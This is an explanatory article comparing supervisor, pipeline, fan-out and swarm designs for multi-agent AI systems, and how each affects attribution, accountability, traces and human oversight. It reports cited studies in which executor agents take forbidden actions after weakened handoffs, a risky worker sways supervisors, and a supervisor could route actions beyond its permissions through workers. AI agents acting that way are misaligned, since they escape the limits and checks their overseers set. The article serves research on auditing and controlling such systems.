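# Supervisor, pipeline, fan-out and swarm: accountability and attribution in multi-agent AI systems

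## The four patterns, and what accountability and attribution mean

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a shared task and can change what the others do or know. Software companies use these systems to write code and to research questions on the web, and some IT departments use them to sort and resolve help-desk tickets. When a system deletes the wrong file or books the wrong flight, someone has to work out what happened, and someone has to answer for it. How the builders connected the agents affects both jobs. Four arrangements are common: a supervisor that delegates to workers, a pipeline of fixed stages, a fan-out of parallel workers whose results a final step merges, and a swarm of peers with no agent in charge.

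### Agents, and the reasons for using several

An agent is a large language model (a program that generates text in response to text) run in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes three steps in the loop: the model plans how to make progress, acts through tools such as a web search or a file editor, and observes the result. It then starts again. A program that sends one prompt to a model and prints the reply is not an agent, because it has no loop. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. It can also hold an action until a person approves it.

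Two agents form a system when they are linked by a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both read and write. The agents can have the same design. Builders often run many copies of one specification, and each copy counts as a separate agent because it has its own context, which is the text the model uses to produce the next step.

Context is also the main reason for splitting work. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes a support agent that has to look up a customer's order while diagnosing a fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to the agent's context, nearly all irrelevant to the fault. A second agent can read the history and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. The guide's other two reasons are parallel search, which covers more ground than one agent can, and specialisation, since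 a model choosing among 20 or more tools often picks the wrong one.

In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent versions typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and the company advises teams to start with one agent. Dividing work among agents can also lose information, which is harder to notice. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, that a single agent keeps its whole history in one memory, while several agents have to compress what they know into messages. The order-lookup agent saves the support agent 2,000 tokens by discarding most of them, so if a discarded detail later matters, it will be missing from the support agent's own record.

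Deliberately connected agents are still less common than the amount written about them suggests. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, banks and start-ups in 2026 and found that most organisations had several agents but were not linking them into systems. The main exception was coding tools that start parallel workers. Some customer-service systems also used a router agent to pass each query to a specialist, usually with only one agent active at a time.

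### The four patterns as graphs

An orchestration pattern determines which agents may pass work or information to which others. It is easiest to picture as a graph, with a dot for each agent and an arrow from each agent to any other it may send to. Kim and colleagues define their systems this way and add a policy for what the graph doesn't specify, such as how the system combines results and when it stops.

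In a supervisor pattern, arrows run from the supervisor to each worker and back, and no arrow joins two workers. In a pipeline, one arrow runs from each agent to the next. In a fan-out, one arrow runs from each worker to the merge step, which may be an agent that reads every result or a few lines of code. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested one design in which the program returned the first successful attempt. In a swarm, any peer may send to any other. With five workers, a supervisor pattern has 10 arrows, a pipeline has 4, a fan-out has 5 and a fully connected swarm has 20.

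A diagram of a fan-out looks much like one of a supervisor with its workers, because a fan-out also needs a dispatcher to hand out the work at the start. The difference is that a fan-out splits the task once and lets every worker run to the end, while a supervisor reads the results and can send out new work over as many rounds as it needs. So a definition of each pattern has to specify who picks the next agent and whether agents run at the same time, as well as how the agents are connected.

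| Pattern | Who may send to whom | Who picks the next agent | Do agents run at the same time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Supervisor to each worker, and back | The supervisor, during the run | Only if the builder makes the calls parallel |
| Pipeline | Each agent to the next one | Nobody during the run; the builder fixed the order | No, for any one task |
| Fan-out | Each worker to the merge step | Nobody; a dispatcher starts all the workers | Yes |
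| Swarm | Any peer to any other, directly or through a shared store | The agent in control, or each agent for itself | One at a time if peers pass control; together if they share a workspace |

The third column is important for explaining a run afterwards. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) distinguishes systems in which fixed code sets the number of model calls from those in which a model does. An investigator can read the order of events from the program if fixed code sets it, but if a model decides the order, the only evidence is what the system recorded during the run.

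Work moves along an arrow by a handoff, in which one agent passes a task, or control over it, to another. Some developers use the word only for passing control. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a page of its developer documentation, distinguishes handoffs, where a specialist agent takes over the conversation, from "agents as tools", where a manager agent calls the specialist and writes the reply itself. The wider meaning covers both, but passing control can leave no agent upstream to notice a mistake. In an example from Strands Agents' *Multi-agent patterns*, a tutorial for a software toolkit, a log-analysis agent hands control to a deployment reviewer and is then finished, so it never sees the result.

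Frameworks also differ in what information a handoff passes on. In the Strands toolkit, each agent sees what the previous ones found. In OpenAI's 2024 Swarm framework, according to *SemaClaw* (2026), the receiving agent gets a set of shared variables but does not automatically get anything else the first agent had worked out.

Few large systems use only one pattern. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a common hybrid in which a supervisor runs the overall job and hands one collaborative part to agents that share a workspace. Strands lets builders put a swarm inside a single step of a fixed graph. A label such as "supervised" may then be true of the top level only. The supervisor receives one result from the group of agents below it, and it can't see their disagreements and mistakes unless someone logged them separately.

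### Three things called a swarm

"Swarm" is the least settled of the four names. In one usage, it means peers that pass control to each other, with only one active at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits OpenAI's Swarm library with popularizing this usage, and the Strands toolkit follows it.

In the second usage, the peers work at the same time and coordinate through a shared store, such as a database or a folder of files. In an experiment Anthropic described on its engineering site, several copies of Claude worked on one code repository. Each copy claimed a task by placing a lock on it, then merged its changes with those of the other copies. No agent assigned the tasks, and each copy usually picked up whatever problem looked most obvious next.

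The third usage covers very large parallel systems that do have an agent in charge. The product page for *Agent Swarm*, from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, describes up to 300 sub-agents working at once under an orchestrator that creates them and collects their conclusions. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as "swarm orchestrators", scores a main agent on how well it splits a task, delegates the parts and combines the results. As graphs, both are supervisor patterns with many workers. Someone who assumed from the name "swarm" that no agent was in charge would look for the fault in the wrong place.

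### Who caused it, who authorised it, who answers for it

Asking who is responsible for an agent's action can mean any of three things. Causal attribution means finding the agent and the step that produced an outcome. Principal attribution means finding the principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acted. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to answer for what the system did.

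A failed booking in Reid and colleagues' study shows how the three differ. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights in a hotel near a conference. The chatbot passes the request in plain prose to a booking agent, without specifying a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes, as it usually does, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

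The immediate cause is the booking agent's guess. The principal is the contractor, who asked for the trip but not for that ticket. The company that put the two agents into service should answer for the wasted fare, rather than the booking agent or the contractor. Within the company, that responsibility falls to whoever it put in charge of travel booking. The agents cannot take on that role. Reid and colleagues observe that agent identities are transient and that dismissal and liability do not deter agents. They conclude that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it.

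Even the first answer is open to dispute, because the chatbot could have asked about the airport before it sent anything, and the fault may have begun there. Researchers who study failed runs need a rule for choosing between such candidates, and most look for the decisive error, roughly the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Sometimes no rule will help, because the harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and would attribute the outcome only to the participating agents as a group.

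The answer also depends on how an investigator asks the question. Lu and colleagues scored each agent's importance in two ways on PlanCraft, a planning test based on the game Minecraft. They either removed an agent and measured how the success rate changed, or kept the agent's role and swapped its underlying model. They then measured how evenly importance was spread, on a scale where 1 means all agents matter equally and lower values mean a few dominate. In the supervised system, the evenness score was 0.580 for removal and 0.929 for swapping. Among connected peers the order reversed, with 0.713 for removal and 0.469 for swapping.

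The supervised result arises partly because a system may not run at all without its supervisor, so removing the supervisor makes it look important whether or not it does its job well. The scores are also averages over many tasks, so they can't be used to identify which agent caused a particular failure. They do show that the answer to "which agent mattered?" depends on the comparison being made.

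Principal attribution fails when an agent has a principal but the records don't identify them. This happens when several people share one service account, when an agent works for many users and nobody records who requested each task, or when the company never linked the agent's identity to an owner. Reid and colleagues think mature identity standards can already close these gaps, at least where one organisation runs every agent.

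Before the first run, a company can name the system's owner, or the person who approves its actions, so that it doesn't have to wait for either investigation to assign accountability. Reid and colleagues recommend this over relying on finding a single culprit later. Naming someone in advance works even when causation is diffuse.

Other writers use the words differently. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. By that definition, a system without adequate records cannot be accountable. If accountability is instead a duty to answer, a company that kept no logs still has that duty but can only answer poorly. OpenAI's documentation recommends the manager arrangement when the main agent should "stay responsible for the final answer", but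 "responsible" here means only that the main agent writes the reply. Moonshot's page claims "clear accountability" as a benefit of training only the orchestrator and leaving the sub-agents unchanged. This is a claim about causes, since such training helps engineers tell which component improved.

### Three ways to compare the patterns

*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review written mostly by Microsoft researchers, takes the usual view that supervision localises responsibility and makes oversight tractable, that peer systems are harder to audit, and that pipelines and fan-outs are often easier to evaluate because they keep clear boundaries between stages. This is an architectural judgement based on other people's work, not on new experiments. The phrase "localises responsibility" also blurs the three questions. A supervisor gives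 an investigator one obvious place to start reading, but its position in the graph does not show which worker introduced an error or identify an accountable person.

Three measures allow a more careful comparison. One is responsibility for an action, which is split into which agent caused it, which principal authorised it and which party must answer for it. A pattern can do well on one of these and badly on another.

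Another is the number of oversight points, which are places in a run where a person or an automatic check can inspect, stop or change the work before it goes on. In the travel example, a booking form with compulsory fields would have been one, because the booking agent would have found the airport field empty and sent the request back. The number varies by pattern, but a raw count overstates the oversight in any system whose reviewers cannot keep up. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve by reflex. The same researchers add that a reviewer without the authority to stop an agent cannot meaningfully intervene.

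The last measure is how fully an investigator can reconstruct events from the trace, the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs, tool calls and handoffs in one run. For a multi-agent system, the trace has to combine each agent's own record with the messages between agents, and those messages are often missing. Anthropic warns that when one alert sets off a cascade of events across five agents, working out what happened takes careful logging and is harder than following a supervisor's decisions in order. In a smaller example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses an add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log contains the second agent's call but not the delegation, so an auditor who relied on it would blame the second agent and never learn that the first had started the task.

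## Pipeline: a planner, an executor and a critic in sequence

A pipeline is the easiest of the four patterns to investigate after something goes wrong. Work moves in one direction, so if the builder saves each agent's output, an investigator can check the outputs in order and find where a right answer became a wrong one. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, did this for more than 5,000 runs of a three-agent pipeline and counted how often the later agents fixed a mistake and how often they made a correct answer wrong.

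### Barrak's experiment

Every task was a multiple-choice question. The planner proposed a first answer rather than a list of steps. The executor answered the question after seeing the planner's output, and the critic reviewed the executor's answer and could replace it. The critic's answer was final. Each role made a single call to its model, so these are agents only in a loose sense.

The questions came from three benchmarks: 127 on programming (PythonIO), 283 on formal logic (LogiQA) and 263 from public exams such as the SAT (AGIEval). Barrak filled the roles with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations, some with one model in all three roles. These models are old now, so the method will probably stay useful longer than the results.

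For each question, Barrak saved the answers from the planner, executor and critic, compared them with the answer key, and marked any stage that had turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. When the final answer was wrong, Barrak blamed the critic if the executor had been right, the executor if only the planner had been right, and the planner in every other case. This rule needs an answer key, which a company won't have for live work. Barrak suggests unit tests or a separate verifier as substitutes.

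Barrak ran each combination as a simple pipeline, in which each agent passed on its output unchanged, and again with structured handoffs. A structured handoff follows a schema, a fixed list of fields that software can check for missing or malformed entries. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an AI agent handling an insurance claim passes on the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and list of documents instead of a paragraph about the claim.

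| Benchmark | Planner, executor, critic | Simple pipeline (% correct) | Structured handoffs (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | GPT-4o in all roles | 57.41 | 77.19 |
| AGIEval | Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | 88.97 | 86.69 |
| PythonIO | Claude in all roles | 61.42 | 97.64 |
| PythonIO | Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 71.65 | 98.43 |
| LogiQA | GPT-4o in all roles | 71.48 | 71.38 |
| LogiQA | Gemini in all roles | 81.34 | 85.16 |

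Accuracy rose in 17 of the 24 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in two. Barrak concludes that structured handoffs prevent the failures of simple pipelines, but the handoffs can't explain all of the gain. Claude answered 53.54% of the PythonIO questions correctly on its own and 96.06% as the planner in the structured pipeline, even though a planner receives no handoff. Something else about the structured runs, perhaps the prompt, must have caused most of that increase.

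The Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o pipeline is better evidence. On PythonIO, Gemini alone scored 99.21% and GPT-4o alone 69.29%. In the simple version, the pipeline scored about the same as GPT-4o alone, so the two nearly perfect Gemini stages barely helped. With structured handoffs, GPT-4o mostly kept the correct answers it received, and the same sequence reached 98.43%, well above the 88.98% GPT-4o scored as a planner in the structured runs.

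### Repair and harm rates

A stage's repair rate is the share of wrong inputs that it makes right. Its harm rate is the share of right inputs that it makes wrong. If a fraction e of the answers entering a stage are wrong, the repair rate is r and the harm rate is h, then the fraction still wrong afterwards is

e′ = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)h

The first term counts the errors that the stage failed to repair, and the second counts the errors that it added.

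As a hypothetical example, suppose the planner is wrong 20% of the time, and the executor repairs 25% of wrong inputs and spoils 5% of right ones. The executor leaves 0.20 × 0.75 = 15% of answers unrepaired and spoils another 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%, so 19% are wrong. If the critic then repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones, the error rate becomes 0.19 × 0.60 + 0.81 × 0.03, or about 14%.

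The executor lowered the error rate by only one point, because right inputs were four times as common as wrong ones. A stage reduces errors only when the input error rate e exceeds h/(r + h), which is about 17% for this executor. With a better planner, wrong 10% of the time, the same executor would raise the error rate to 12%. Barrak's data show a faint sign of this. As the planner on PythonIO, Gemini made 3 errors in 381 runs, and the pipelines it started finished with 4.

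Barrak's published rates can't go directly into the formula because they are shares of all runs rather than of wrong or right inputs. Barrak describes them as aggregated over all experiments, but they correspond to the AGIEval runs. The counts in brackets follow from the number of AGIEval runs in each role and reproduce the final AGIEval accuracy exactly.

| Role | Model | Runs | Wrong answer made right | Right answer made wrong |
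|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 789 | 1.27% (10) | 0.25% (2) |
| Executor | Claude Sonnet | 789 | 10.01% (79) | 0.25% (2) |
| Executor | GPT-4o | 526 | 2.28% (12) | 1.33% (7) |
| Critic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 789 | 2.66% (21) | 0.25% (2) |
| Critic | Claude Sonnet | 526 | 3.04% (16) | 1.90% (10) |
| Critic | GPT-4o | 789 | 5.20% (41) | 0.89% (7) |

The planners got 377 of 2,104 AGIEval answers wrong. Executors corrected 101 of those (27%) but changed 11 of the 1,727 right answers to wrong ones (0.6%). That left 287 wrong answers for the critics, who corrected 78 (27%) but changed 19 of the 1,817 right answers to wrong ones (1.0%). The error rate fell from 17.9% to 13.6% and then to 10.8%.

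Barrak reads the table as showing that Claude is an excellent executor and Gemini a weak corrector, but the comparison is unfair to Gemini, which had far fewer errors to repair. In one of its three combinations, Claude executed plans from GPT-4o, the weakest planner, while Gemini only received plans from Claude or itself.

### Why the first answer counts for so much

Barrak found that the planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of failure. On AGIEval, Gemini was wrong in 7.35% of its runs as planner and GPT-4o in 40.49%. The counts above imply that all three stages had the wrong answer in at least 198 of the 228 failed AGIEval runs (87%). Under Barrak's rule, all of these failures count as the planner's.

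But a question that all three agents got wrong may have been too hard for them. The planner goes first, so it gets the blame whether its answer misled the others or they would have failed anyway. To distinguish these cases, someone would have to rerun the failures with a correct plan and count how many succeed. The definition of a decisive error requires the same test. The low harm rates suggest that later stages would usually keep a correct plan, but those rates come from questions the planner could answer.

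Planners cause a smaller share of failures in some other systems. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, attributes 18–29% of failures to planners and orchestrators and about half or more to the agents that browse, edit code or otherwise act on their environment. The low repair rate seems to be more general. *MASIF* (2026), a study of intermediate errors in multi-agent runs, found that when a run recovered from an error, it was usually the agent responsible that fixed it or worked around it. Agents corrected their own errors in 20.3% of cases and worked around them in another 14.3%.

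An error can also get harder to recognise as it moves through a pipeline. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline that extracts figures from company filings, computes changes, writes a narrative and reviews it. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the first stage's output. In their example, an inflated cost figure for Boeing becomes an 8.3% increase, and then a sentence about "significant cost headwinds". A separate model, which looked for suspicious claims without seeing the source documents, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the first stage's output and 50.9% in the last stage's.

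Longer chains don't always produce more unsupported claims. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272 in three-agent chains, although factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Its agents received the original question and every earlier answer, whereas Singh and Pawar's received only the previous agent's text, so later agents had nothing to check a figure against. That difference may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies' results.

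### When the critic lets an error through

An error gets repaired only if the critic notices it, the pipeline acts on the objection, and the replacement is right. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured each step on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. One model attempted each problem once and got 48 wrong. Different reviewers then judged the same solutions, and the solver revised any that a reviewer rejected.

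A reviewer from a different model family rejected 27 of the 48 wrong answers. The solver changed 24 of them, and 12 became right. None of the 52 right answers became wrong. When the solver's own model did the reviewing, it rejected 41 of the wrong answers, but only 9 were corrected. It also rejected 18 right answers, and did little harm only because the solver kept 15 of them; the 3 it changed became wrong. A third, much weaker reviewer approved nearly everything and changed no final answer. With only 100 problems, the difference in overall accuracy with the first two reviewers (64% and 58%) isn't reliable.

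Other experiments found the loss at different steps. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a planner, executor and reviewer on 4,181 competition problems. 86% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error, but useful criticism changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time. Requiring the executor to acknowledge the criticism lowered accuracy. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found that when a later stage rejected earlier content, the replacement was wrong 53–94% of the time.

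Attribution methods differ on who is responsible for an error that the critic should have caught. Barrak's rule assigns blame to the critic only when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, never when it misses an error. At least one benchmark of failed runs does assign blame to a verifier that overlooks an error. Either convention can be reasonable, since a correct plan or a sharper critic might have prevented the failure, but anyone comparing blame statistics needs to know which convention produced them.

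Accountability depends more on whether the check could have worked. Singh and Pawar's reviewer had no source documents, so it could test only whether a report was internally consistent, and a wrong figure repeated throughout would pass. The person who designed that check should answer for the miss, as should anyone who installs a reviewer too weak to solve the problems it reviews. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the queue of work to see how many of them human reviewers catch. The same test would show whether a critic agent is useful.

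Without such a test, a critic's approval may mean little. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier at the end of a set of retail tasks rejected 83 of 137 invalid results and 16 of 92 correct ones. It was a useful filter, but 54 of the 130 results it passed were still invalid.

### Checks between the stages, and what they cost

A pipeline runs its stages in a fixed order, so a person can review the work at every handoff before the next stage starts. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running engineering simulations, one agent writes a problem specification and another turns it into a simulation plan. An engineer approves each document before the next agent begins. The saved documents also record what the engineer approved, which is useful if the simulation later turns out to answer the wrong question. A team can also use saved outputs to return to the last good stage without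 restarting the whole job.

Early checks seem to work better than late ones. Singh and Pawar checked the numbers in each handoff against reference figures and passed corrections to the next agent. Only 16.2% of the planted errors reached the final report, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end and 60.7% with no check. The check after the first stage caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three checks together caught 76.9%.

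Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design. The end check could flag an error but had no later agent to fix it, whereas a real team could send the report back. The gates also had the benchmark's reference figures, and a company would need its source data in an equally checkable form. Even with those figures, in about a third of the cases the gates caught, the next agent removed the wrong number without adding the right one.

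Pipelines are slower because each agent waits for the one before it. Barrak reports that structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as simple single-model runs, and that median response time rose from about 2 seconds in light configurations to 20–25 seconds in heavy ones. Three Geminis in sequence beat one Gemini by about a point on AGIEval, by less on LogiQA and not at all on PythonIO. Yang and colleagues found a larger gain, with 85.2% accuracy against 78.8% for a single agent with retries, but their system used eight times as many tokens. Human approval at each handoff adds further delay.

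Pipelines are also rigid. An executor that discovers a false assumption in the plan has no way to report it to the planner, so it has to work around the problem or carry on. Barrak attributes some of the small accuracy losses to strict handoffs that limited what later agents could do. The Google and MIT study found that dividing a task whose steps depend closely on each other can also reduce accuracy.

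### What free text loses and a schema cannot catch

Free-text summaries keep facts better than the conditions attached to them. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had three models summarise 36 workplace scenarios for another agent, then scored how well details were preserved, from 0 (lost) to 1 (word for word). When summaries were limited to 25 words, the facts needed for the task scored at least 0.97 on every model, while phrases such as "for the scheduler only" or "not confirmed" scored between 0.56 and 0.69. A planner's guess can therefore reach the executor as a plain statement, and someone reading only the handoff would not know that it was uncertain.

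A handoff can also mention a requirement without presenting it as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a reviewer that notes a missing security approval, a handoff that describes the approval as a formality, and an executor that sends the document anyway. When they replayed 64 weakened handoffs, executors took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs, partly because their instructions treated mere caveats as non-blocking. Restoring four fields to the handoffs (the stop, the missing condition, who can grant it and what to do meanwhile) reduced the rate to zero. Telling the executors to check for authorisation reduced it to 1.6% but did not repair the handoffs, so an investigator who looked only at final actions would have missed the fault.

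Adding fields helps only if the agent fills them in correctly. For two of the three models Wang and colleagues tested, a schema preserved restrictions slightly worse than free text did. When the experimenters supplied a correct list of who could see each fact, neither of the two main models leaked anything in 48 trials. When they reversed the list but kept the format, one model leaked in 44 of 48 trials and the other in 38.

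Software can reject a booking form with no departure airport, but it will accept one that names the wrong airport. The booking agent then has less reason to ask about it than if the field were blank. In Barrak's pipeline, every answer was a single letter from A to E, so even the wrong answers were in a valid format.

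## Supervisor: Anthropic's Research system

In a supervisor pattern, an agent chooses the steps during the run, whereas a pipeline's builder fixes them in advance. A supervisor can therefore handle the same question differently each time. Anthropic's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents, works this way. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives enough detail to follow a question from start to finish.

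### One question, step by step

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for a list of companies building AI agents in 2025. The lead agent, which is the supervisor in this system, plans an approach and saves the plan to a separate memory. The system cuts off the agent's context beyond 200,000 tokens, so the agent could otherwise lose its plan during a long run.

The lead agent then creates workers and writes each one a brief with an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task. Anthropic settled on detailed briefs after shorter instructions failed. When the lead agent just told its workers to research the semiconductor shortage, one researched the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

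The lead agent's prompt also has rules about how many agents and tool calls to use. A simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might need two to four workers making 10 to 15 calls each, and a complex question might need more than ten workers. Early versions sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question.

The lead agent usually starts three to five workers at once. Each one searches, evaluates what it finds and chooses its next search, without contact with the others. It then returns condensed findings, in this case a list of companies. The lead agent waits for the whole group, combines the findings, and decides whether to send out more workers or change its strategy. When it has enough information, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the source documents to work out where each citation belongs. The user then receives the cited report.

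### The gain, the cost and Anthropic's later advice

On Anthropic's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores, but the gain is presumably relative, so it could mean a rise from 30% to 57% or from 45% to 86%. The system did best on questions that split into many independent searches. For example, it found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched one after another and failed.

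In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many. That is nearly 4 times as many as the single agent, within the range the company later reported. The extra tokens probably explain much of the gain. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic doesn't report how well Opus 4 would have done alone with the same number of tokens.

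Anthropic has since become more cautious about multi-agent systems. In a later guide, it describes teams that spent months building them, only to find that a single agent with a better prompt did equally well. For teams that need several agents, Anthropic still recommends starting with a supervisor in most cases, because it handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination.

Anthropic's developer tools have also moved away from the 2025 design. They now run workers in the background by default, and the lead agent waits only when its next step needs a worker's report. A larger change is the "dynamic workflow", described in *Multiagent orchestration*, the documentation for Managed Agents, Anthropic's service that runs agents for developers. In this design, the lead agent writes a program that runs the workers and combines their results. Anthropic suggests it for most work that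 needs more than one agent, including deep research.

A saved copy of that program would show an investigator the planned order of the work, as a pipeline's code does. But the agent writes the program during the job, so an investigator can't rely on code the builder wrote beforehand. These are tools for developers, and the Research feature may still work as it did in 2025.

### One place to check and log

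In the 2025 design, the lead agent delegates every task, so an investigator who has its instructions can tell whether it described a task badly or a worker did the task badly. In the semiconductor example, the instruction was vague enough to allow all three workers' searches, so the wasted effort started with the lead agent. An investigator who couldn't see that instruction would think the worker that researched 2021 was at fault.

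The design also leaves room for a person or an automatic check to review the plan before any worker starts, the briefs before the lead agent sends them, and the findings before it combines them. Anthropic's 2025 description doesn't mention human approval at any of these points, but the lead agent waits for each group of workers to finish, and a check could run during that pause.

Background workers make that pause less reliable, and dynamic workflows have no built-in approval step before they start. A developer can tell the agent to describe its plan and wait for permission, but Anthropic warns that nothing enforces this instruction.

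Managed Agents collects permission requests in one place. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*, an earlier version of the same documentation, a worker's request for approval to use a tool appears in the main activity stream with the worker's name. One reviewer can therefore handle every worker's requests, but with up to 25 workers open at once, that reviewer could soon be approving them without thinking.

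The principal is fairly easy to find in Research, because each run starts with one user's question. It can be harder when workers act on outside services. In Managed Agents, all the workers in a session use the same stored credentials, so a service such as GitHub might record only the account that made a change. An investigator would need the session's records to find out which worker made it.

Workers also tend to assume that a request from another agent is properly authorized. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each worker only the permissions its task requires and rechecking authority before every privileged action. Otherwise, a supervisor could get a worker to do something the supervisor isn't permitted to do itself.

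### The supervisor as a bottleneck

Because everything passes through the lead agent, its mistakes and delays affect the whole system. Anthropic gives the example of a code review in which one worker checks security and another checks the architecture. If the security worker finds a flaw in the login system that affects the architecture, the architecture worker receives that information only if the lead agent identifies the connection and passes it on. Important details are often lost after several such handoffs.

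If the supervisor fails, all the work stops. Even a working supervisor can cause delays. In the 2025 system, one slow worker could block the whole run, and the lead agent couldn't redirect a worker that had gone off course. Anthropic saved regular checkpoints so that a run could resume after an error. Its engineers found that small changes to the lead agent could change the workers' behaviour unpredictably. A fault that appears in a worker may therefore come from a recent edit to the lead agent.

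The lead agent can also repeat an error it had no chance to detect. Anthropic's human testers found that early agents kept choosing content farms (sites written to rank highly in search results) over better sources such as academic papers. If a worker returns a false claim from one of these sites as a finding, the lead agent may have no reason to reject it. The citation agent could then attach an accurate citation to the false claim, though readers could still follow the link and judge the site.

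Anthropic reduced this problem by adding advice on source quality to the prompts. The next section covers the Google and MIT study, which measured how well a central agent keeps errors in general from spreading.

A supervisor may also trust the wrong worker. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, gave each supervisor four workers, one of which had a risky goal. They varied the descriptions of the workers' models that each supervisor saw, sometimes without changing the models themselves. These descriptions affected which workers the supervisor gave tasks to and whose advice it followed. Supervisors often acted on the risky worker's advice even when another worker had contradicted it.

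Of the three defences Mao and colleagues tested, hiding the labels helped most consistently. Certifying that the labels were genuine made outcomes more harmful, perhaps because it gave the supervisor more reason to rely on them. Labels probably matter less in Research, where the workers Anthropic described were all Claude models, than in systems that mix models from several companies. In a mixed system, an investigator would need to know which model did the work and what the supervisor was told about each worker.

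### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a worker researching AI companies finds two founding dates for the same company, one on its website and another in a news report. The worker picks one and returns it. The lead agent's trace contains the brief and the chosen date, but not the other date or the reason for the choice.

If the date is wrong, that trace will show which worker supplied it, but not whether the worker searched badly, trusted a poor source or misread a good one. The trace may still explain the lead agent's decision well, since the agent had only the summary to work from. An investigator needs the worker's trace to find out whether the date was justified.

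Supervisor systems lose this evidence by design. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for its coding tool Claude Code, recommends using a worker when a side task would fill the main conversation with search results, logs or files that the user won't need again. An investigator may need that material after a failure.

Managed Agents keeps each worker's reasoning and tool calls in a thread separate from the main stream, which shows when each worker started and finished. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the session as an append-only log, meaning that software can add entries but not change earlier ones. The log covers every model call, tool call and result, so an investigator can reconstruct a whole run from it. The transcripts remain until the customer deletes them.

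OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, also separates a worker's result from its full transcript. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, the parent agent receives the result as a message while the transcript stays on disk. If a worker has workers of its own, each agent receives results only from the level directly below. With three levels, the top agent's trace is two summaries away from the original evidence.

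For some kinds of output, Anthropic recommends that workers save their results to a file and send the lead agent only a reference. This avoids what the company calls a "game of telephone", in which each retelling loses information. The file also gives an investigator the worker's full answer, though that answer may omit failed searches and rejected sources.

A customer who keeps every transcript may still not see everything that influenced the lead agent. Managed Agents lets the lead agent consult a second model, called an advisor, about plans and difficult decisions. With some advisor models, including the newest Opus, the lead agent reads the full advice but the customer sees only a placeholder.

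Reid and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the strategy the model follows, but they still consider it one of the best tools available for understanding an agent's decisions.

### What Anthropic monitors

Users of Anthropic's Research system complained that its agents were missing obvious information, and the engineers couldn't see why. The agents might have been writing bad search queries, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools. Running the question again might not have helped, because agents can behave differently even with the same prompt.

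Anthropic then added full tracing to the live system, which let its engineers diagnose failures and fix them systematically. To protect users' privacy, the company monitors patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions but not the contents of individual conversations. From these patterns, engineers could learn that the lead agent creates too many workers or that one tool keeps failing, but not whether a particular web page supported a sentence in a user's report.

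A user who disputes a report would need someone to examine the contents of the run that produced it. Anthropic doesn't specify in its 2025 description whether it keeps those contents, or who could access them after a complaint.

An investigator would also need to know which version of the system produced the report. When Anthropic updates Research, it moves users to the new version gradually and keeps the old one running to avoid disrupting runs in progress. Two people who ask the same question on the same day may therefore get answers from different versions.

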